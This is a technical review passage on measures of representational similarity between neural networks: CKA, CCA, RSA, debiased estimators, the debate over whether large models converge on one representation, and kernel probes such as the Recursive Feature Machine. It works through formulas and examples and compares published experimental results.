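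Rotating a layer's activations replaces X with XR, where R is an orthogonal matrix. Since RRᵀ is the identity, (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XXᵀ, so the Gram matrix stays the same. Reordering the units is a special case of this. Multiplying all activations by one constant does not change the score because the constant cancels, nor does adding the same vector to every activation vector, because centring removes it.

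Other invertible linear maps change the score. Stretching the first unit tenfold turns (u, v) into (10u, v), and the CKA between the two layers is (100 + 1)/√(2 × 10,001), or about 0.71. To two decimal places, this is the same score as if v had been removed from the second layer. As with the participation ratio, the score changes although the available readouts do not. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that duplicating units has the same effect as stretching them. A layer with a hundred copies of u and one of v has the same kernel as (10u, v).

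The spectrum explains this. Let pᵢ and λᵢ be the unit-length eigenvectors and the eigenvalues of K_c, and qⱼ and μⱼ those of L_c. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(pᵢ·qⱼ)² / √(Σᵢλᵢ² · Σⱼμⱼ²).

Every pair of directions contributes its squared overlap to the score, weighted by the product of their eigenvalues. A few directions with very large variance can therefore largely determine the score.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) brought CKA into the study of neural networks and presented its sensitivity to some invertible linear maps as an advantage. The paper proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map is useless for wide layers. If two layers have the same width, and the activation vectors of the n inputs are linearly independent in each, some invertible map turns one set of activations exactly into the other. The measure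 must then give both layers the same score against any third layer. This is a practical problem because some convolutional layers have more units than there are training images.

Another argument against ignoring scale is that the scale of a direction carries information. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions of large variance, and networks with different random seeds develop similar leading principal components. A measure that ignores scale cannot distinguish a pair of networks that share only their largest components from a pair that share only their smallest.

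Whether scale should count depends on what a researcher means by "similar". *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) considers networks that encode more features than they have units, so the features must overlap. If two such networks encode the same n features in m units through independent random maps, their linear CKA is only about m/n when m is much smaller than n. For 1,000 features in 100 units, the full formula gives about 0.09. Yet if each input has only a few active features, every feature may still be exactly recoverable from both networks.

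A difference in encoding alone can produce a low CKA. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, some pairs of networks with identical features had lower CKA than pairs that shared only some features but compressed them less. When they recovered the features with sparse autoencoders trained on the known answers before comparing the networks, the agreement rose to nearly 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming independent random maps is pessimistic, since networks with similar training may also encode features in similar ways.

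### The layer-matching test

To compare measures, Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test with a known answer. If two networks differ only in their random initial weights, layer 5 of the first should be more similar to layer 5 of the second than to the second's other layers. They trained ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and counted how often the corresponding layer was the most similar under each measure. They then repeated the test on ten transformer encoders with 12 sublayers each, trained to translate English into German. Activations can be taken from four points within a sublayer, so the last column gives ranges.

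| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% | 70.5–76.5% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% | not reported |
| SVCCA | 15.1% | 84.7–90.8% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |

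The last three rows are versions of canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of units in each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. Plain CCA averages the squared correlations over all pairs. SVCCA first discards the directions with the least variance, and PWCCA gives more weight to pairs that account for more of the activations.

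On the convolutional networks, CCA did about as well as guessing, while linear CKA was almost always right. The gap between HSIC and CKA comes entirely from CKA's normalisation. Without it, a layer with large activations can look like the best match for many other layers.

The transformer results are quoted less often and are much less favourable to linear CKA. Plain CCA beat it at three of the four points. The transformer layers all had the same width, and the test used 75,804 tokens, probably far more than the number of units, so the difficulty with wide layers did not arise. The convolutional result therefore does not show that CKA is the better measure in general. Passing the test shows only that a measure can distinguish layers at different depths, which is a modest requirement.

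Some of the other findings have independent support. In a convolutional network with eight times the usual depth, CKA was high between the last layer and more than half of the others. The accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer likewise stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, had similar early layers but less similar late ones. In the last layer before the class scores, two networks with different seeds shared a subspace of about ten dimensions, which is also the number of classes. This is consistent with the roughly ten large eigenvalues that Canatar and Pehlevan found in their best network.

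### CKA as average agreement between readouts

CKA is defined geometrically, without reference to any computation. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA can also be interpreted in terms of what a later layer could read out.

Take centred activations X and a task z, which assigns a target number to each of the n inputs. Choose the readout weights w that maximise

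(1/n) zᵀXw − (b/2)‖w‖².

The first term rewards outputs that covary with the target, and the second penalises large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives w = Xᵀz/(nb), so the readout's outputs on the n inputs are

Xw = XXᵀz/(nb) = Kz/(nb).

The best readout multiplies the target by the Gram matrix. Up to a constant, it is the ridge regression solution with a very large penalty. The same steps for the second layer give outputs proportional to Lz.

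The agreement between the two readouts is the inner product of their outputs, which is proportional to zᵀKLz. Now let the task be random. Suppose that the target values have mean square 1 and that the values for any two different inputs are uncorrelated, as when a coin toss decides each label. Then the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix, and

E[zᵀKLz] = tr(KL · E[zzᵀ]) = tr(KL).

For centred activations, the average agreement between the two layers is HSIC, apart from a constant factor. Dividing it by the square root of the product of each layer's average agreement with itself gives exactly linear CKA.

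We can check the four-input example this way. For labels z, the readout from (u, v) produces (u·z)u + (v·z)v, and the readout from u alone produces (u·z)u. The inner product of the two is 4(u·z)², which averages 16 over all sixteen ways of assigning ±1 to the inputs. The inner products of each readout with itself average 32 and 16, so the score is 16/√(32 × 16), which is again about 0.71.

### How the penalty gives CCA and GULP

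Harvey and colleagues then replace the penalty b‖w‖² with the more general wᵀGw, where G = aC + bI and C = XᵀX/n is the covariance matrix of the units. The new part, a·wᵀCw, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. In each case the readout multiplies the part of the target that lies along a direction with variance η by η/(aη + b). The measures differ only in this factor:

| Measure | G | Factor for variance η | (u, v) against (10u, v) |
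|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | bI | η/b | 0.71 |
| GULP | C + λI | η/(η + λ) | 0.95 with λ = 1 |
| CCA | C | 1 | 1 |

With CCA's penalty, the readout is ordinary least squares. It reproduces any part of the target that is a linear combination of the layer's units, even along directions where the layer varies little. Rescaling a unit doesn't change the score, and every direction counts equally, including those that are mostly noise. The normalised agreement is the average squared canonical correlation when the two layers have the same width.

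GULP lies between CCA and CKA because it uses the ridge regression penalty. *GULP* (2022) defines this distance through the largest gap between two layers' performance over all ridge regression tasks. Harvey and colleagues show that its square, estimated from a sample, is the average squared difference between the two readouts' outputs. The last column uses the cosine instead of the distance so that the three rows are comparable. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) uses the penalty (1 − α)C + αI, which moves continuously from CCA to CKA as α goes from 0 to 1.

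The choice between CKA and CCA therefore depends on which readouts are of interest. If later layers can easily use low-variance directions, as experiments on GPT-2 and OLMo-2 suggest they sometimes do, CKA gives those directions too little weight. But CCA cannot distinguish useful low-variance directions from noise. A measure built on linear regression also may not carry over to other readouts. In preliminary experiments, GULP stopped predicting performance on new data when the later task used logistic instead of linear regression.

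### An average over tasks that nobody cares about

The random tasks behind CKA are unrelated to the content of the inputs. For 10,000 photographs, a typical task labels each one by coin toss. "Cat or dog" is one direction in a 10,000-dimensional space, and the average does not favour it over any other. A task's contribution depends only on how much variance the two layers' kernels give it. Since networks tend to give simple features more variance than complex ones, a high score may mostly reflect simple features shared by the two networks.

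The average can hide large differences between tasks. On the four inputs, the layers (u, v) and u have a CKA of 0.71. Their readouts agree perfectly on the task z = u, but on the task z = v the second layer's readout produces only zeros. If the first layer is (10u, v) and the second is 10u, the CKA rises to 0.99995, even though the second layer still contains no information about v.

Agreement on every task is a much stronger condition than high average agreement. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes this distinction in terms of usable information. If two representations are similar for the task of reconstructing the input, they are also similar for every task whose answer is a function of the input. Similarity on one such task does not imply similarity for reconstruction, because two networks can solve the same task while discarding different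 irrelevant details. Low CKA between two accurate classifiers may reflect only differences in those details.

One remedy is to choose which tasks to average over. In the framework of Harvey and colleagues, any other distribution of tasks z replaces the identity matrix with the kernel K_z = E[zzᵀ], and the average agreement becomes tr(K K_z L). For example, a Gaussian kernel for K_z gives more weight to tasks in which similar inputs have similar targets. Their framework also shows that the best and worst agreement on any single task of fixed size are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KL + LK)/2.

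*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) restricts the comparison to classification tasks. For each pair of image categories, the method finds the direction in each representation that best separates the two categories, projects every image onto it, and correlates the two sets of projections. The score is high if the same images are typical of their category, or ambiguous, in both representations. The paper compares neurons in the visual cortex of two macaques with 43 networks trained on the ImageNet photographs.

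After correction for noise, the correlation was about 0.57 between the monkeys but averaged only 0.29 between networks and monkeys. More accurate networks tended to be less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between ImageNet accuracy and similarity. Earlier work with the Brain-Score benchmark had found that similarity to the brain rose with accuracy before levelling off. The new result isn't conclusive, because it uses 100 neurons from each of two animals, but it shows that restricting the tasks can change the conclusion.

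### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists face a harder version of the same matching problem because brain scans and network layers yield different types of measurement. Their usual method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008. For each system, RSA builds a table of dissimilarities between the responses to every pair of stimuli, then compares the tables. For example, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* builds such tables for 24 objects from brain scans, electrical recordings and the layers of a convolutional network, and compares them by rank correlation.

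RSA and CKA grew up in separate fields, but Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that they differ only in details. If the dissimilarity is the squared Euclidean distance, then

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

The first term is constant along each row and the second is constant down each column, so centring removes both and leaves −2K_c. The factor of −2 appears for both networks and cancels in the cosine. RSA with squared distances, centring and a cosine is therefore identical to linear CKA.

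Most RSA studies do not centre their tables, which can change the result considerably. For the single units u and v, CKA is 0, but the cosine between the uncentred distance tables is 0.5 because both units place some of the same pairs of inputs far apart. The ordinary correlation over the six pairs of inputs, another common choice, is −0.5. Williams gives a similar example with three stimuli in two dimensions, where the uncentred cosine cannot fall below 1/3.

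In practice, CKA and RSA may still give similar rankings. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) computed both on the same brain scans, and the scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. But a CKA score of 0.4 does not mean the same thing as an RSA score of 0.4. Scores also depend on how many inputs and units researchers sample, and they can be manipulated. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) studies a distance between the centred kernels instead of their cosine.

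### What a Gaussian kernel adds

Linear CKA can miss a nonlinear relationship. If one layer contains u and v, and the other has a single unit that computes their exclusive-or, uv = (1, −1, −1, 1), the linear CKA is 0 even though the first layer completely determines the second. With a Gaussian kernel whose width σ equals the median distance between the inputs in the first layer, the score is 0.17, and halving the width raises it to 0.47.

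The narrower kernel detects more because it responds mainly to which inputs lie close together. Williams shows that Gaussian CKA corresponds to centred RSA with the dissimilarity 2 − 2k(x, x′), which grows with distance and then levels off, so differences among large distances barely affect the score. As the kernel width σ increases, the score approaches that of linear CKA. A very narrow kernel gives an uninformative score, because as σ approaches zero each input becomes similar only to itself, and any two layers that keep all inputs distinct score 1.

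Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance, which also keeps the score independent of the overall scale of the activations. They found that linear and Gaussian kernels gave similar results in most experiments. In the layer-matching test, the Gaussian kernel did not improve results on convolutional networks, and the narrowest width made them worse. On transformers, a width of 0.4 times the median beat linear CKA at all four points, scoring 98.1% against 73.6% at the end of the sublayer. No single width was best everywhere, and there is no established way to choose one without a test whose answer is known. According to *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025), researchers almost always use the linear kernel. The linear kernel has an exact interpretation in terms of linear readouts, but it misses relationships like exclusive-or.

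## When does a similarity score mislead?

Linear CKA measures how well readouts from two layers agree, averaged over random tasks. Researchers usually want to answer other questions, such as whether two networks work in the same way or whether a network resembles part of the brain. The score can mislead on those questions because it can be close to 1 for unrelated layers and close to 0 for layers that do exactly the same job. Small samples, directions of very large variance, rescaling that the next layer undoes and a few outlying inputs can each cause such errors. All four are relevant to the claim that large models are converging on a single representation.

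### Too few inputs

Suppose that two layers have p units each and that every activation is independent random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. After division by p, the inner product of an input's activation vector with itself is close to 1, and the inner product of two different inputs' vectors is a random number of size about 1/√p. As p grows, both Gram matrices therefore approach the identity matrix, and the CKA between the layers approaches 1 even though they have nothing in common except that each input is similar to itself.

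The size of the effect follows from the definition. For n inputs, the diagonal entries contribute about n to the sum of entrywise products, and the other entries cancel on average. The squared length of each matrix is about n + n²/p. This gives

CKA ≈ n/(n + n²/p) = p/(p + n).

With 1,000 inputs, random layers of 100 units score about 0.09, layers of 1,000 units score 0.5 and layers of 100,000 units score 0.99.

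Brain imaging studies often record far more measurements per photograph shown than there are photographs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared two convolutional networks with brain responses to photographs of objects, recorded with functional MRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG). As controls, they replaced the brain data with random numbers or shuffled it so that responses no longer matched the photographs. Standard CKA was high for random data. For MEG, it was the same whether or not the responses matched the photographs, so the score was no evidence that the networks and the brain responded to them in similar ways. For functional MRI, matched data scored only slightly higher than shuffled data.

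The correction is to leave out the comparisons of each input with itself. Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero. The unbiased estimator of HSIC, which Song and colleagues derived, is

[tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·1ᵀK̃L̃1/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

The last two terms do the centring. Using this estimator in all three places in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which can be negative. In experiments by Murphy and colleagues, debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data and slightly positive for functional MRI, and it showed no alignment for MEG.

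*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) gives exact averages over all ways of shuffling the inputs of one layer. For n inputs, standard CKA averages √(PR_A · PR_B)/(n − 1), where PR_A and PR_B are the participation ratios of the two centred kernels. Debiased CKA averages zero, with a typical deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))), or about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. The inflation in standard CKA therefore depends on how many directions share the variance, and the number of units matters only because it affects how many do. Real layers usually spread their variance much less evenly than random noise does, so the random-noise value, p/(p + n), overstates their inflation.

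### Too few units

Debiased CKA comes out too low when a neuroscientist records only a small sample of the neurons in a brain region, as is usual. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar et al., 2025) traces the error to the denominator. The denominator compares each system with itself, so it includes pairs in which a neuron is compared with itself, and these pairs make it too large. The numerator has no such pairs because it compares neurons in one system with neurons in the other.

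If the two populations have participation ratios γ_a and γ_b, and the experiment records Q_a and Q_b neurons, debiased CKA is too low by a factor of about

1/√[(1 + (γ_a − 1)/Q_a)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b)].

Two perfectly aligned populations with 300 equally important directions and 200 recorded neurons each get a score of 0.40 instead of 1. The score shrinks by a factor that depends on dimensionality but not on the true alignment. A brain region with high-dimensional activity can therefore seem less similar to a network than a region with simpler activity, even when the true alignment is the same.

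Chun and colleagues remove the pairs that match a neuron with itself, as well as those that match an input with itself. This makes each HSIC term unbiased, but their CKA estimate still has a small bias because the ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Averaging the HSIC terms over N independent samples before taking the ratio shrinks this bias in proportion to 1/N. Someone who has the activations of every unit in an artificial layer and wants to describe only that layer can use the correction for inputs alone.

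### A distance that can be estimated without bias

*Centered Kernel Distance* proves that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased, and therefore studies the distance between the two centred kernels:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2·HSIC(K, L).

The HSIC terms here are population values, taken over all inputs and units. Each kernel is an average over units, so width alone does not increase it. Each HSIC term is an average over small groups of distinct inputs and units, so the same average over the sampled groups is an unbiased estimate of it. Sums and differences of these estimates are also unbiased.

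For M inputs and N_X and N_Y sampled units, the paper proves that the variance of this estimate is at most

C · (CKD² · ε + ε²), with ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y.

C depends on how extreme the responses of individual units can be. The rate does not depend on the dimension of the input space, because the distance is an average over pairs of inputs, and averages converge at the same rate in any number of dimensions. Estimating the distance doesn't require learning how even one neuron responds across all possible images, which would take a number of images that grows exponentially with their dimension.

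The bound also helps in choosing how many images and neurons to use. With 10,000 images and 100 neurons per system, ε is 0.0201, but with 200 images and 200 neurons per system, it is 0.015. Beyond a certain point, adding images hardly helps without also recording more neurons. Tests on image networks and on recordings from two macaques supported keeping the two numbers about equal.

The bound has an unspecified constant, so it does not directly give error bars. The paper recommends estimating them by resampling inputs and units together, but this becomes unreliable when the true distance is close to zero. The distance also lacks CKA's normalisation, so doubling all activations in both systems makes it four times as large. Its statistical advantages therefore come with a drawback when two systems have activations on different scales, and the paper does not present it as a replacement for CKA.

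### A few directions with most of the variance

A similarity score can miss a difference between two layers even when it is estimated correctly, so larger samples do not help. In the four-corner example, the layers (u, v/10) and u have a CKA of 0.99995, even though a readout can recover v perfectly from the first and not at all from the second.

The total share of variance that one layer predicts in the other has the same weakness. Here u predicts 99% of the first layer's variance, because v/10 accounts for only 1%. Reporting the fit separately for each direction reveals the difference, with 100% for u and 0% for v. CCA would also reveal it. Testing whether v matters to the network requires removing it and checking whether the output changes.

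Irrelevant activity can also lower the score. Suppose that a layer in one network contains only u, and a layer in another contains u plus 99 uncorrelated units of the same variance that no later layer uses. The CKA is 1/√100, or 0.1, although both networks rely on the same unit. *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) penalises similarity to a reference network in order to train networks that solve the task differently. CKA was unsuitable as the penalty because a network could have lowered it by keeping the reference solution in a few directions and filling the rest with irrelevant activity.

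They instead penalised how well the new network's activity linearly predicts the reference network's activity. Extra activity cannot lower that score, because the reference solution can still be read out from the new network. Predicting the new network's activity from the reference network's has the same problem as CKA, because extra activity lowers the score. In the example with 99 extra units, it falls to 1%.

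The penalty produced real differences between networks. One task was to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected. All 40 ordinary networks stored the running total in the same way, as a position along a line of nearly stable states. The penalised networks used oscillating activity instead. Such alternative solutions also performed better on some difficult versions of the tasks.

### One function, many kernels

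Suppose that a layer passes its activations h to the next layer's weight matrix W. Multiply h by any invertible matrix A, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The next layer receives

WA⁻¹Ah = Wh,

exactly as before, so the network computes the same function. But the layer kernel has changed from h(x)·h(x′) to h(x)ᵀAᵀA h(x′). The two are equal if A is a rotation, but usually not otherwise.

An ordinary ReLU layer allows only some of these changes, because a general mixture of ReLU outputs is not the output of a ReLU layer. Reordering the units and multiplying each by its own positive constant are still allowed, and the rescaling alone can bring CKA close to zero. Suppose one network has the layer (10u, v) and another has (u, 10v), with outgoing weights that cancel the factors of 10. The CKA between the layers is 200/10,001, or about 0.02. With a factor t in place of 10, it is 2t²/(1 + t⁴), which tends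 to zero as t grows, although the two networks compute the same function for every t.

*Contravariance Theory* establishes the general result that networks computing identical functions can have a linear CKA that tends to zero, through unequal scaling, duplicated units or extra units whose effects cancel out. The paper's main purpose, however, is to find conditions under which two networks must be alike, and it relies on the kink in a ReLU's response where its input crosses zero.

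Suppose that, at each of two consecutive layers, an affine map converts the inputs of one network's units into those of the other's. If the first layer's kinks were in different places in the two networks, no affine map could make the second layers agree. Every unit that the task uses must therefore have a counterpart in the other network, up to a constant factor. A unit counts as used if the data fall on both sides of its kink and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. If the task needs at least m used units in a layer of d units, at least m/d of the units match. For example, if the task needs 80 units in a layer of 100, at least 80% match.

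A second theorem assumes an affine match only at the final layer, but also assumes that both networks are minimal, meaning they have no redundant units. The match then extends back through the earlier layers for all weights except a set with probability zero. In transformers, the theory predicts matching feedforward units and attention heads, but only an affine match in the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output.

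The paper acknowledges that it is an open question whether trained networks are close to minimal. Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 with the same task and architecture, and found that only a few percent of neurons had a close counterpart in another copy. If the theory is right, either those networks are far from minimal or their final layers agree too loosely. Even where units do match, CKA can be low because the theorems do not fix a unit's scale or how many duplicates it has. The paper proposes removing duplicates and standardising scales before computing the score.

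Training can also determine the scale. Shi and colleagues studied linear autoencoders, which compress an input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. Under idealised gradient descent, the imbalance between the two matrices never changes, so each run keeps the scaling from its random starting weights, however much data is used. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, removes this freedom in scale. Multiplying a direction by t and dividing its readout by t changes the penalty from a + b to at² + b/t², which has a single minimum.

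In the experiments without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size had a CKA within 0.01 of 1. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more training examples. Nonlinear image networks followed the theory less closely. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, distances agreed in all 96 pairs, as predicted. But inputs also had the same nearest neighbours in all 96 pairs without weight decay, contrary to the prediction.

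A direct test of whether two layers can do the same job is to join the two networks through a trained map, as Csiszárik and colleagues did. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* shows why the test must run in both directions. A layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself can serve as the map, but the output can't replace the input if the layer has discarded something the task requires. The paper divides the joined network's accuracy by the original accuracy for each direction and keeps the lower value. The layers (10u, v) and (u, 10v) would score a perfect 1.

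### Moving a few inputs

Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 and 2023 that shifting a subset of the inputs in activation space changes CKA. According to Murphy and colleagues, Davari's group also showed that one can deliberately raise or lower the score by any amount without changing what the network does.

Adding a single unit can make CKA low even when the network's output stays the same. Suppose a layer's variance over 10,000 inputs is spread evenly across 100 directions. A new unit is active for only ten of those inputs and has an outgoing weight of zero, so it cannot affect the output. If the unit moves those ten inputs to about 32 times the typical distance from the mean, the CKA between the original and altered layers is about 0.10.

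The same trick can make unrelated layers look alike. If two layers with nothing in common each gain a unit that singles out the same ten inputs, their CKA is about 0.99. Neither correction for sampling catches this. Debiasing removes only the diagonal, which would be enough if a single input had moved, but ten inputs that move together also become very similar to one another. Shuffling lowers the average score to about 0.0004, so 0.99 looks like strong evidence of a relationship, even though the layers share only which ten inputs are outliers.

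Massive activations in language models produce such outliers even without an attack. Two models could have a high CKA across tokens mainly because both have massive activations at the first token. Researchers can clip and rescale the activations, as Wang and colleagues did. They can also report the score with and without the most distant inputs.

Another option is mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, which compares neighbours instead of kernels. For each input, it finds the k closest other inputs in each representation and records the fraction that the two lists share. The score is the average of these fractions. Moving ten of 10,000 inputs changes only their own lists and the few others in which they appeared, typically about 0.2% of all entries.

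### Are large models converging on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if trained on different kinds of data. They tested this by giving images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The more capable the language model, the more closely its representation of the captions resembled a vision model's representation of the images. The 2025 survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* collected similar findings from vision, language, speech and neuroscience.

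Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models would score higher even if nothing had converged, because they are wider and deeper. In the original set-up of 1,024 image–caption pairs, the number of dimensions ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of pairs. Depth matters because studies usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which rises by chance as the number of comparisons grows.

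Their correction repeats the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers, after shuffling the captions relative to the images. From many such shuffles they take a threshold τ that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, and report

(s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ,

where s is the original score. They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, and correlated each measure with the capability of the language model:

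| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gaussian CKA with a narrow width, which depends on the distances between close neighbours, showed no alignment after correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models' representations are becoming more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 is above zero, so the result weakens but does not refute the case for global convergence.

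*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the two measures in this comparison differ in two ways. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore tests a global measure that ignores distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length, and counts the links that two trees share. This overlap generally rises with model size, even after the correction by Gröger and colleagues.

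The trend flattened for both neighbours and trees when You and colleagues also required shared links to have similar relative lengths. At their strictest setting, a length difference of 0.01% cuts a link's weight to 37%, so the weak result there is unsurprising. The gradual flattening at milder settings is better evidence that distances agree less than neighbours do.

The tree may be less global than it seems, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In 136 pairs of models, Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links two trees shared. The remaining links, which connect separate groups of neighbours, overlapped more than expected by chance in nearly all pairs. It is not established whether that overlap grows with model size.

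Shi and colleagues also dispute the correction. For nearest neighbours, the chance level is k/(n − 1) at every layer, but for CKA it depends on the participation ratio and so differs between layers. The layers with the highest chance level therefore determine the threshold for the best pair, even if a different pair produced the best score. If a small model scores 0.20 with a threshold of 0.05, and a large one scores 0.25 with a threshold of 0.15, the corrected scores are 0.16 and 0.12, which reverses their order.

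Something like this happened in real model families. The table shows the average rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model:

| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Debiased CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer, and correcting it changed these trends by at most 0.06. When the comparison used only the middle layer or only the last layer, the trend in ordinary CKA kept its sign after correction in all four families. The disappearance of the CKA trend is therefore weak evidence against global convergence. The evidence for global convergence is not strong either, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three model sizes each.

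Vision and language models differ in which inputs they place further apart. If they ordered all distances the same way and only stretched large and small distances differently, CKA would fall but every neighbour list would be preserved. Such stretching explains little of the discrepancy. After fitting the best straight line between the two sets of squared distances, allowing any increasing curve explained only about 0.1% more of it.

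Agreement on neighbours also depends on what fraction of the images count as neighbours. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that it falls sharply on larger sets of images if k stays the same. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, enlarging the set from 256 to 16,384 images reduced the median overlap between vision and language models from 0.091 to 0.0085, with k = 10. The overlap in the larger set is still about 14 times the chance level, up from 2.3 times in the smaller one, but it means that a typical pair of models shares, on average, less than 1% of an image's ten nearest neighbours. When k grew in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed nearly constant. The models agree much more on an image's broad neighbourhood than on its closest matches.

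Even the trend in neighbour overlap depends on whether extreme activations are clipped. Huh and colleagues clipped them before scaling each vector to length 1. With clipping, the correlation with model size at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models was 0.84 for neighbour overlap and 0.70 for CKA, after subtracting the chance level. Without clipping, the correlations were −0.92 and −1.00, respectively.

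## Can kernel methods find a concept in a model's activations, or remove it?

Similarity scores compare whole layers, but researchers often want to know about a single concept, such as whether a layer's activations indicate that a message is toxic. They can test for the concept with a kernel classifier and use the directions the classifier relies on to change what the model writes. In published comparisons, however, kernel classifiers usually beat linear ones by only small margins. Removing a concept is harder than finding it. After a concept is removed for one kernel, classifiers using other kernels can still detect it, and the methods that prevent most classifiers from detecting it are guaranteed to work only under ideal conditions.

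### Kernel probes

A linear probe predicts a concept from a weighted sum of activations, w·h(x). A kernel probe predicts it from

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(h(xᵢ), h(x)),

where the xᵢ are labelled training inputs and k is a nonlinear kernel such as the Gaussian. The probe judges a new input by its similarity to the labelled ones, so the boundary between classes can curve. If a layer consists of the coordinates u and v and the concept is their exclusive-or, a linear probe gets at most three of the four corners right. A Gaussian kernel probe gets all four.

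This flexibility makes a good score harder to interpret. A probe with a Gaussian kernel can compute exclusive-or from the raw coordinates, so its success does not show that the layer had already computed exclusive-or, unless the same probe does worse on an earlier layer.

A linear probe can also usually fit any labels exactly when there are fewer prompts than units. The linear and kernel probes then differ only in which of the many perfect fits training produces, and this affects their predictions on new prompts.

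A linear probe also produces a direction in activation space, its weight vector w, which researchers can inspect or add to the activations. But a kernel probe's gradient points in different directions at different inputs. The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) condenses these gradients into a few directions.

### The Recursive Feature Machine

Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced the RFM in 2024. It is kernel ridge regression with a kernel that adapts to the labels. Feng, Reich and colleagues (2026), in *DANCE*, apply it to the output of a frozen image encoder. Apart from an exponent that they tune, their kernel is

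k_M(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖_M / L), with ‖v‖_M = √(vᵀMv),

where z and z′ are activation vectors, L is a width and M is a matrix that determines how much each direction counts towards distance. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set M to the identity, which gives ordinary distance, and fit kernel ridge regression to the concept labels.
2. Compute the gradient of the fitted predictor f at every training activation zᵢ, and replace M with the average M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(zᵢ)∇f(zᵢ)ᵀ. This is the average gradient outer product (AGOP).
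3. Fit the regression again with the new M in the kernel.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few rounds, then take the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues as the concept's directions.

For any unit vector v, vᵀMv is the mean squared slope of f in the direction v. The next round therefore weights each direction by how much the prediction changes along it, so directions that do not affect the prediction get zero weight.

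This reweighting can greatly change which inputs the kernel treats as similar. Suppose that a layer has 100 independent units of equal variance and only one matters for the concept. In the first round, the other 99 units account for 99% of the average squared distance between inputs, so two inputs that agree on the relevant unit may still look very different. Once M puts all its weight on that unit, the kernel compares inputs on it alone.

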